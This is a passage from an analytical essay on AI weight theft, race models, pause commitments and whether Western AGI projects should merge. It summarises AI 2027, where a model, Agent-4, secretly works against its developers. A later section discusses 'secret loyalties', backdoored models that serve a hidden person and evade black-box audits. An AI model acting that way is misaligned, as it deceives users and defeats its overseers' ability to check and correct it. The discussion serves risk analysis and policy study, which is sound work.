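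Defenders of the more relaxed view add that small thieves aren't very dangerous, because doing great harm with a stolen model would take computing power worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which is hard to hide. That's true of building the model's successor, but extracting instructions for a biological weapon would take very little computing power, and the thief wouldn't need the model afterwards. One reply was that such a weapon is still much less likely to kill everyone than a misaligned superintelligence is. Even if that's right, it only justifies worrying more about large thieves, and small ones still shouldn't be tolerated.

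The order of events also matters. Suppose a company with ordinary commercial security builds a model that speeds up its research tenfold. A foreign state copies the model almost immediately. The company's government then finds out and locks down the laboratory. The foreign state has the tenfold speed-up but can't see what the company builds next, and the company's government feels it must hurry to stay ahead. This combines the disadvantages of theft and secrecy. If the lockdown had come first, the company would have kept its lead and its government would have been in a stronger position to negotiate.

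Locking down first is very difficult, because the company has to keep a determined state out of an internet-connected system that thousands of employees use. Without preparation, the company may have to stop work while it installs the protection. Some would welcome the pause, but it would probably come too early. A pause is most useful once the company has a very capable model to study, not just before.

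Protecting the weights doesn't require hiding the model's existence. If the public knew that X had a year's lead, it could press X to use that year to work on safety and reach an agreement with Y.

### The stolen model in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of a weight theft is in *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in 2025 after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario shows what some well-informed forecasters found plausible, but it isn't evidence of what a theft would do. The theft happens in February 2027, and *AI 2027* warns that its forecast is much less well grounded for events after 2026.

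In the story, OpenBrain is the leading American company. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has roughly 12% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese intelligence wants to steal OpenBrain's weights, but it may get only one chance because it expects OpenBrain to notice a theft and tighten its security. It has to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one that may be harder to reach.

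By January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples how fast the company finds better training methods. OpenBrain keeps the model to itself. A small group of insiders, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies inside the company know what it can do. Kokotajlo warned about this situation in his essay on secret projects.

The spies take the weights the next month, shortly after the American government asks for better security. OpenBrain notices and tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks and the attacks do little serious damage. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. Russia also tries to steal the model and fails. Russian spies regularly obtain research secrets from American companies, but Russia has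 no major AI project that could use them.

DeepCent, which does have such a project, is running a retrained version of Agent-2 by August. It is two months behind OpenBrain and still moves at only half the pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. Those two months amount to about two years' worth of progress on training methods, because OpenBrain has been making about a year's worth every month since June. But DeepCent's AI also makes its research on training methods ten times as fast, so it could close that gap in under three months if OpenBrain stopped.

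In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against them. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to its predecessor until they understand the problem. But the evidence is circumstantial, and company leaders know that DeepCent could take the lead if OpenBrain pauses.

Then somebody leaks the safety team's memo to *The New York Times*, which gives outsiders their first chance to ask for a pause. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee to oversee the company jointly with its executives. Opponents of a pause tell the committee that DeepCent is two months behind, and the theft of the weights has helped make a pause look too risky.

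The theft may not fully explain the narrow gap. DeepCent was only six months behind before the theft, and Chinese spies kept sending research secrets home until the summer. The scenario has no version in which China fails to steal Agent-2, so it gives no estimate of how much larger OpenBrain's lead would have been. It also assumes that OpenBrain's new security prevents another theft of weights. That assumption would be less plausible if the most capable models turned out to be small, since smaller files are easier to steal.

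### How long a pause would need to be

Anthropic has reportedly made a lead over competitors a condition for pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic released a substantially different version on 24 February 2026. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which the company kept when it revised the document in July.

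*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the change in a personal capacity, from someone who had pushed for it. It accepts that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments", but points out that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. It also blames the company for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

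Under a rule like the one Semafor described, a theft would shorten the time available for a pause and could also release the company from its promise to pause. Believing that a rival had its weights might be enough to release it. Even without a theft, a lead of a few months over the nearest competitor might not count as significant, in which case the promise would rarely apply.

A pause that everyone joins doesn't depend on anyone having a lead. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. A report in Axios' *First look* (2026) goes further and proposes that the United States and China agree on a "verified slowdown", with the development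 of superintelligence spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

The American government has not been receptive to a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If Washington won't accept a pause while China is still working, an American lead may give safety researchers little extra time, and they would then lose little from a theft.

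How much time safety work needs also matters. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about Plan A, a proposal for slower development, write that the problem of making advanced AI pursue its developers' aims can probably be solved, but not in three months. Plan A would let a pause continue indefinitely if the problem remained unsolved.

In the original example, if X is cautious, it can spend up to 2 months on safety work after a theft and up to 14 months without one. If the work takes six weeks, X can finish it either way. If it takes five years, X can't finish in time on its own, even with perfect security, and needs an agreement with Y. If it takes between 2 and 14 months, X can finish in time only if the weights aren't stolen. Nobody knows whether the work would fall in that range, so people who agree on all the other numbers can still disagree about how much harm the theft would do.

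*Pause from behind losing heroically* argues that pausing could be a good strategy in some desperate situations even for a developer that is behind. It advises against this unless the developer knows it is in such a situation, because pausing could make matters worse. A company that follows this advice might pause even after a theft had wiped out its lead, but it would be giving up its own chance of winning, which is a lot to expect of a company with investors.

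The debate's version of the example assumes that X would use some of its extra year to negotiate with Y. *AI 2027* gives some reason to doubt this. In August, China is behind and has good reason to want an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere, and American officials mostly prefer to increase their lead. A longer lead would give X more time for talks but could also make X less interested in them.

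## What models of AI races say about sharing

In the worked example, a theft changed who might finish first. The possibility of theft could also change how hard companies try. If a rival can copy the winner's model, winning is worth less because the lead won't last long, and losing is less harmful because the loser can soon have the same model. Both sides then have less reason to race, so better protection for a company's weights could make the race worse. Economists and political scientists have built several mathematical models of AI races that help to test this argument. None includes theft directly, but they show what happens when the prize shrinks, when rivals catch up and when each side can see what the other is doing.

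### A prize that someone can steal

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extreme worlds. In the first, anyone can easily steal any model. Training one brings no profit or military advantage, so only a group willing to fund it as philanthropy would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the second, theft is impossible. Whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries have a huge incentive to invest and hurry. The real world is somewhere in between, and each improvement in security moves it a little towards the second.

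The post then gives some evidence against its own argument. Governments could almost certainly steal the leading companies' models already, which should make investors reluctant to pay for them. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated aim of building AGI. Perhaps theft doesn't take away most of what investors are paying for. A government that copies a model for its intelligence service isn't competing for the company's customers, and a thief with few chips couldn't serve many customers anyway. If so, the threat of theft would discourage governments seeking a military lead more than it would discourage companies seeking sales.

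The argument also applies only to leaks that people expect. A company that trusts its security will race for the full prize, even if a spy is already copying its work. The post leaves misuse aside, but concedes that anyone mainly worried about misuse has a much stronger reason to want good security.

Danger alone may not slow a race if the prize for winning is large. In standard investment theory, a firm facing a costly and irreversible mistake has good reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that this reason can disappear when the winner gains a large advantage, because a firm that waits risks coming second. The competitors then deploy as if there were no risk, however large the shared catastrophe would be. In such a race, reducing the winner's advantage might do more good than issuing stronger warnings about the danger.

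### How a narrow lead makes the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so once a team has won, the risk depends only on that team's precautions.

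A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team must set its safety level at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team's expected payoff is about *s* − Δ if it undercuts the leader and *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, where *e* is its enmity toward the leader. The second team gains nothing by undercutting as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, up to the maximum of 1. If the teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1), the risk of disaster is 40% when the lead is 0.6 and 70% when it is 0.3.

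The paper gives formulas for the overall risk under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table applies them with *μ* set to 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
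| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity makes teams more willing to cut safety precautions, and adding teams usually makes the race closer. Knowing how capable they or their rivals are adds to the risk because teams can tell when cutting precautions would be to their advantage. A team that knows it is weak cuts them, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. A team that doesn't even know its own strength can't react in either way.

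However, when capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know every team's strength than for each to know only its own. With two teams, *μ* at 0.5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67% when teams know everyone's strength and 78% when they know only their own. More teams can also lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own strength, because only weak teams then take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

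The expression Δ/*e* is useful for thinking about leaks, though Armstrong and his co-authors don't apply it to them. A leak that helps the second team catch up reduces Δ and makes the leader less careful. The *expectation* that the winner's model will leak reduces *e*, because the losers would share in the winner's success, and this makes the leader more careful. If a leak halves the lead and nothing else changes, the leader takes half the precautions. If the teams also come to expect so much leaking that *e* falls to a quarter of its old value, the leader takes twice the original precautions (up to the maximum). The argument about the prize can therefore be right about future leaks even when today's leak does harm.

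Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries as one way to build trust and reduce enmity. But they mean voluntary sharing, and a theft would probably increase enmity.

### When catching up lowers the risk

Later models partly disagree with this. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. In its model, public knowledge of capabilities is usually less risky than private knowledge. News of a surge could therefore reduce competition if it revealed a very large lead, but make the race more dangerous if it revealed a small one.

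A close race can be safer than a lopsided one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is very far behind won't deploy early because it would probably lose anyway, and one that is level with its rival may not need to. The danger is greatest when a capable and hostile state is behind but could still win by deploying early. If that state catches up, the shared risk falls. But if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is weak, catching up raises the risk because it gives a state that would have waited a reason to deploy.

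A leak might therefore make both sides safer if it let a capable enemy catch up completely, but it could do a lot of harm if it let a competitor that had no hope of winning catch up halfway. The second outcome seems more likely during a surge. In *AI 2027*, for instance, DeepCent has OpenBrain's stolen model but fewer chips, so it is close enough to hope to win but is still falling further behind.

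Some experimental evidence supports the idea that being behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier actions, and their general attitude to risk did not fully explain their choices. This pattern fits the model, though people playing a simplified game may not behave like governments or companies.

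### Slowing down without being able to see the other side

In Armstrong's model, the teams choose their precautions once. If they could watch each other and react, information might help them slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this case with two companies that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each company profits from its own progress and loses from its rival's.

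If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety research out of self-interest. If it is moderate, either outcome can last. Two companies can keep holding back because each knows that if it starts racing, the other will too.

This threat is weaker if a company can hide its progress. Suppose each company sees its rival's models only after a delay of *L* months. A company that secretly goes at full speed gains *L* × (1 − *g*) months of progress before the other notices. With a delay of six months and *g* at one half, it gains three months. It keeps that lead because both companies then race at the same speed. In the middle range of danger, the companies can keep holding back only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate how many months would be too long. They do find that, whatever the delay, the companies race if the danger is low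 enough and hold back if it is high enough.

In some models of AI races, companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it. An employee who leaks news of a surge also shortens the delay before a rival learns of it, but only if the rival believes the leaker. A company that expects its secrets to come out only occasionally may still think cheating is worthwhile, so a reliable inspector would deter it better than the chance of a leak.

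Theft of a model could deter cheating too, because a lab gains little from secretly building a lead it will soon lose. But the theft would also speed up the rival.

### Gan's three laboratories

Those models show the direction of an effect but not its size. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify a race among three AI labs through a takeoff period. This period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It resembles a capability surge, except that all three labs go through it together.

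Each lab divides its computing power between customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. At full speed it gives 50% to capability research and 5% to safety, and takes 18 months to finish. Its total computing power doubles every six months whatever it does. There are diminishing returns, so quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the speed. If a lab gives a share *x* to capability research throughout, it finishes after *T*(*x*) months, where

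e^(γ*T*(*x*)) = 1 + (*x*₀/*x*)^ε × (e^(γ*T*₀) − 1).

Here *x*₀ is the full-speed share of 50% and *T*₀ is 18 months. The exponent ε is one half because of diminishing returns. The growth rate γ is (ln 2)/12 per month, so the lab's research capacity doubles every year.

Suppose a lab cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its computing power. Over 18 months, research capacity grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.83, so the last bracket is 1.83. The square root of *x*₀/*x* is √2, or 1.41, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or about 3.59. Research capacity takes 22.1 months to grow by that factor, so halving the research share delays the lab by only about four months. The delay is short because the lab's computing power keeps growing. To stretch the takeoff to 69 months, the lab would have to cut capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, which is nearly a pause.

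The danger in Gan's model is a loss of control over misaligned AI. Some of it comes from using a capable model and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both kinds, and a year of it at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Slowing down allows more time for this research but also adds months of exposure. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of the extra research outweighs the added exposure.

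A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys everything for all of them. If *H* is the total danger over the whole period, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance.

If they survive, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, and the three labs share the other half equally. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning, from a third if all three labs are level to 55% if it is a year ahead of two level rivals.

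Gan compares the race with a common rule that gives every lab the same research share, set at the level that is best for the three labs together. Safety research stays at 5% in all the results below.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
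| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Raising every lab's safety research to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1% under the common rule, but only to 53.6% in the race. The racing labs respond to greater safety by giving all their remaining computing power to capability research. For the same reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to slow the race. This voluntary agreement, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers safety audits but not speed.

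### Why more labs race harder

A lab in Gan's model slows down only if the extra safety is worth the delay. Gan measures the benefit of a delay by how much it reduces *H*. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it reduces *H* by at least 0.0025, which matches the 0.25% by which they discount the future each month. A racing lab accepts another month only if it reduces *H* by at least 0.083.

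Part of the difference comes from the harm each lab's speed does to the others. A lab gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger it adds, which triples the required benefit to 0.75%. The other 7.5 percentage points come from the prize, because a lab that waits loses part of its chance of winning to its rivals. With *N* labs, the requirement is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *r* is the monthly discount, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

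It is hard to say how much of the risk is due to the prize, because the prize and the labs' failure to count all the danger they cause multiply each other's effects. If speed no longer affected who won, 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule would disappear. If the labs already counted all the danger they caused, the same change would remove only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is about 65%, and it falls to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%.

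Each additional lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from, and each lab takes a smaller share of the danger into account. With two labs, a month of delay must be worth 5.0%, compared with 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. As labs are added, capability research rises from 11% of computing power to 50% and then to 95%, the most possible after safety research. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81%.

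These figures assume that an extra lab adds no danger of its own if all the labs keep the same research share. If each lab does add danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but Gan finds that total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

### If every lab published everything

Another result is more favourable to sharing. If every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, the labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule, even though nobody forces them to. Gan calls this the ideal form of open source.

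There are two reasons for this. First, each lab's discoveries reach the others immediately, so working faster doesn't improve its chance of winning the prize. Second, each lab's research moves all the labs forward together. With three labs, one lab's extra research brings the finish closer by a third as much as if all three had done it, and adds a third as much danger. The benefit and the danger shrink by the same factor, so the lab makes the same choice as the industry would. Removing the prize contest while keeping the labs' work separate would not quite achieve this, as the table shows, because each lab would still ignore two thirds of the danger it caused.

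Real publication falls short of the full, immediate sharing in the model. A lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the contest. Labs may also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up that work. The model also leaves out that foreign competitors can read published findings. Its result applies to labs that share everything with each other, so it doesn't show that an open-weight release by one company would slow anyone down.

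### Where the numbers break down

Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates of real risk. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, and other inputs are Gan's assumptions. He also set the strength of the contest to make racing labs spend exactly 50% on capability research, so the model is not evidence that real labs would spend that share.

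For some inputs, no contest of any strength makes three labs settle at 50%:

- The takeoff at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. Each month is then so dangerous that a lab can reduce its exposure by hurrying.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Even without a prize to win, the labs then go past 50%, because they discount the future and each counts only a third of the danger it adds.
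- The chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start would still be above about 49%. The main scenario uses 40%.
- More than about 79% of the danger comes from having capable models in use, as opposed to training stronger ones. The main scenario uses half.

The first case is a real concern because the forecasts Gan cites give median lengths of 9 to 18 months for this stretch of progress. The second is too. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, and Gan argues that the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

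The labs may still race despite the failures. If the contest keeps its original strength and takeoff lasts 12 months, the labs go as fast as they can and the chance of catastrophe is 79%. The benefit of slowing down is less certain. If safety research made no progress during a delay, waiting would only add exposure, and even the common rule would not slow the labs.

The model also leaves out a surge by one company. All the labs start with equal capabilities, and each chooses one research share for the whole period. When one lab alone cuts its research to the common-rule level, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. That is discouraging for a lab that wants to set an example, but it doesn't show how much a company could help by pausing when it is already a year ahead.

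### Constant leaks and single leaks

If every lab's discoveries reached every other lab within days, and all of them knew it, the labs would be close to the ideal form of open source and would have little to gain by hurrying. This is an inference from Gan's model, which Gan doesn't apply to leaks.

Partial leakage would work more like a weaker contest, in which a head start matters less. If a month's head start improved a lab's odds half as much, the labs would give 8% of their computing power to capability research, the takeoff would last 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it improved them twice as much, as it might with better security, the labs would race as fast as they could and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%. On these inputs, the argument about the stolen prize is right, provided that leaks are regular enough for the labs to plan around them.

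A single leak, by contrast, doesn't make the next advance less valuable to the lab that keeps it secret, and it may bring another competitor into the race. Going from three labs to four raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, and going from two to three raises it from 53% to 75%. The increase is largest when the leader had no competitors. With one lab, Gan's formula gives the same result as the common rule, so a leak that created a single rival would raise the chance from about 6% to 53%.

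This is a good argument for keeping a surge secret, but it only works if a company with no rivals is patient enough to cut capability research to almost nothing. In the model, the company is patient because it has a low discount rate and no other reason to hurry. A company that wanted power, or whose investors wanted a quick return, might behave very differently.

Constant leakage could also fail to end the race if it ran in only one direction. A state that steals from a company doesn't publish its own research in return, so it can add its private work to what it stole and get ahead. Regular leaks would also spread dangerous abilities to criminals, a risk that Gan's model leaves out because it covers only the danger from misaligned AI.

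A leader could instead share on purpose and ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leader gives a laggard some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The paper compares this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Paying the laggard in money may not work, because the laggard can foresee that the leader will have no reason to keep paying once it is far enough ahead. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. The bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

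Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leak could help by bringing a distant laggard into that range, or it could narrow the gap so much that a bargain is no longer possible. Either way, the leader has less knowledge left to offer in a bargain, and the laggard has gained some without promising anything in return.

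## One Western project or several: would a leak keep power in check?

In Gan's model, a single patient developer is much safer than three competing ones. But the model covers only the risk of AI escaping control, and a developer with no rivals could also do great harm with AI that obeys it. People who hope a leak would restrain such a developer assume that several holders of advanced AI are safer than one. That assumption is also central to a debate about whether the West should merge its AI projects.

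A merger has had some official encouragement. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first (Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, asks what would change if several projects became one. In the version posted on LessWrong, they define centralising as either merging all the projects or shutting down all but the leader, so strict rules for several companies don't count. "Western" mostly means American.

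A capability surge could have the same result without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson worry that a company that automates its own research could pull so far ahead that the other projects no longer matter. Their arguments about a merger therefore also apply to a company with a secret surge.

### What competitors do for everyone else

Competitors can expose malpractice. A rival company has staff who understand how a leading model works, and it gains customers if it can show that the model is unsafe or biased. Few other outsiders have both the expertise and the motive. Competition may also lead companies to publish safety research or build safer products, if customers care about safety and can recognise it.

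Competition also gives the public access to good AI systems, because companies with rivals have to sell them soon, to many people, at low prices. A project without rivals could keep its best model for itself and sell an older one. Hadshar and Davidson think access would matter far more with future systems than with today's chatbots, because people without it would have much less power to shape their own lives than people with it.

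Separate companies are also separate centres of power. The American government would probably work closely with any AGI project, but the president can't be equally close to five companies. With a single project, the government and the developer would become less independent of each other, and the project would gain access to the government's other resources.

A merged project could reproduce some of these checks. It could license its models to many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law could ban it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But without rivals, the project wouldn't have to sell its products to stay in business, so it would sell them only as long as the rules required it to. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its rules.

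In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry most about a coup that leads to permanent dictatorship. They describe how senior officials could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, then use them to build up power until they could take over. They recommend that AI projects share their best systems with several stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

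### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if it serves the interests of a particular person or group without its users or auditors knowing. It might give advice that slightly favours its developer's chief executive, or contain a hidden trigger, called a backdoor, that changes its behaviour. If soldiers and officials came to depend on such a model, whoever it served would have a great advantage in a coup.

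*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models that escape black-box audits, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. It also describes a leading model, already in public use, that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour, and outsiders know about it, which suggests that crude loyalties can be caught.

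Secret loyalties are easier to catch when there are several developers. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* points out that loyalties are uncorrelated across companies, so one company's models can help check another's. In a single project, the models doing the checking might share the loyalty they are meant to detect. The same post predicts that an attacker would use an automated AI researcher to install the loyalty, which would make a surge a particularly convenient time to try. But fierce competition could give chief executives an excuse to skip the internal checks that would catch a loyalty.

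Leaked weights would help less with this than a separately developed model. A copy of a model has the same loyalties as the original, so it can't be used as an independent check. The recipient could examine the model's internals, which black-box auditors can't do, but would still need to know what to look for. If a foreign state found a loyalty to an American executive, it could publish the evidence, though many Americans might not believe it, or it could keep quiet and try to exploit the loyalty. If it found nothing, it might rely on a model that was loyal to someone else.

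Leaked research ideas would preserve more independence. A second company could use them to train its own model and reach similar abilities without copying the hidden loyalties of the first company's model.

### Several projects, well guarded

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. They hold this view tentatively, but say more firmly that nobody should be confident a merger would be good. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

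Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefits of a merger to be small. Combining all American computing power could speed up the work, but bureaucracy could slow it down, and China might respond by speeding up too. Regulation could limit racing between separate American companies. But they accept that good regulation is hard and may not happen, and that China may lack the chips to respond, in which case a merger could lengthen the American lead and reduce racing.

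In their view, strong security probably reduces racing whether there is one project or several, because the risk of theft makes any lead worth less. If theft has a 50% chance of wiping out a 12-month lead, the lead is worth six months on average, and a cautious government might plan as if it had no lead.

In a footnote to the LessWrong version, they acknowledge the opposite argument, that very easy theft would give the United States less reason to race. But they note that such theft would probably make the spread of dangerous capabilities much worse, and they still expect better security to reduce racing on balance. They add that behaviour depends on the *perceived* lead, so better security might not calm a government that doesn't trust it.

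The same authors favour several projects and oppose theft. These positions are consistent because most of the benefits they expect from competitors come from companies that build their own models, sell them to the public and operate under the same laws. A thief who copies a model does not have to do any of these things.

They do suggest a controlled way to share weights. A government could require the leader to sell other AGI projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more chips. The leader would keep its newest model to itself but couldn't gain an unlimited lead.

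This rule would limit the gap in capability, whatever the pace of progress. If effective compute normally grows tenfold in a year, the models on sale would be about a year behind the best one. A surge that tripled the pace would cut that lag to about four months. The government could also decide who was allowed to buy and what security they needed, which nobody can do after a leak. The leader would still have more chips than some of the buyers, and Hadshar and Davidson expect it to remain hugely powerful.

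### Stolen weights in a rival state

Theft is more plausible as a check on power between countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved itself fast enough. Other countries might preserve the balance of power by threatening war or the loss of essential chipmaking parts until the leading country gave them the weights. A theft would give one of those countries the weights without the threats.

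A leak might also remove a reason for war. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for a country trying to build superintelligence first. If rivals can steal the work, they may keep pace and the country gains little. If they can't, they may attack its data centres before the project is finished. Someone who thought the danger of attack was large could see some spying as a way to reduce it. Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement that nobody will build superintelligence, with inspections to confirm it.

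How much a theft would balance power depends on the thief's supply of chips. A state with a fifth of the leader's computing power could run only about a fifth as many copies of the same model, or about 6,000 AI agents against the leader's 30,000.

That might be enough for deterrence. A country with 200 nuclear warheads can deter one with 1,000 if it is sure some of its weapons would survive an attack. Stolen AI would offer similar protection if it gave the weaker side an attack the stronger side couldn't stop. But if the stronger side's agents can find and block the weaker side's attacks, having five times as many agents could be decisive. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence. A weaker state with nuclear weapons may therefore not need the stolen model to be safe, or may be unsafe even if it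 has the model.

The balance would also be temporary. At the speeds in the worked example, the two sides have equally good models for only four months. After that, the leader has a better model as well as more chips, unless the thief steals again.

A leak to China would not protect citizens from their own government. Katzke and Futerman note that whoever controls a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. The Chinese government has no duty to give American voters access to its copy, and it would be an unlikely ally for people trying to prevent an American coup. News of the theft might even help the plotters, since a president could cite it when demanding emergency powers or more secrecy. Chinese citizens, meanwhile, would face a government with a powerful new tool.

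*AGI and World Government* offers a rough way to judge such changes by counting the people the project's rulers represent. Going from one dictator to a democratic coalition of 100 million people multiplies that number by 100 million, while going from a few hundred million people to all 8 billion multiplies it by only ten or so. By that measure, a theft that gives a second autocrat the same AI as the first achieves very little. It could still matter, because each autocrat might prevent the other from ruling the world.

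### Leaks at home

A leak to another American company could provide more of the missing checks. The recipient would have experts who could evaluate the leader's methods, customers who wanted a similar product and enough chips to serve them. It could remain independent of the leader and the government. Research ideas would probably be more useful to it than weights, which it couldn't openly use. Leaking either could also intensify the race, as several race models predict.

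A leak would keep power in check only if another company still had a lot of chips. A full merger would combine the American companies' computing power, leaving nobody else in the country able to use leaked weights on a large scale. A university or newspaper might be able to test the model, but it couldn't offer the public an alternative. A leak is therefore a poor substitute for keeping several projects, and it would most restrain a company whose domestic rivals are behind but still have plenty of chips.

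A leak to a legislature would work differently, because Congress can act without running thousands of copies of a model. Once it knows who can give the model orders, what the safety tests found and whether anyone has switched off a safeguard, it can hold hearings, call witnesses or refuse funding. Unequal computing power doesn't weaken this kind of check, although a majority in Congress would have to believe the leaker and be willing to act.

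A leak to the president could have the opposite effect. *AGI and World Government* expects the government to intervene if a private company is about to build AGI, and warns that it could set up its own project in haste and without other countries. News of a surge could then bring about the single national project that Hadshar and Davidson fear. But leaving the company alone is also dangerous, because its chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and corporate governance isn't designed to control political power. The note therefore favours a government-led project run by a coalition of democracies, under a temporary agreement.

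### More projects, more gambles

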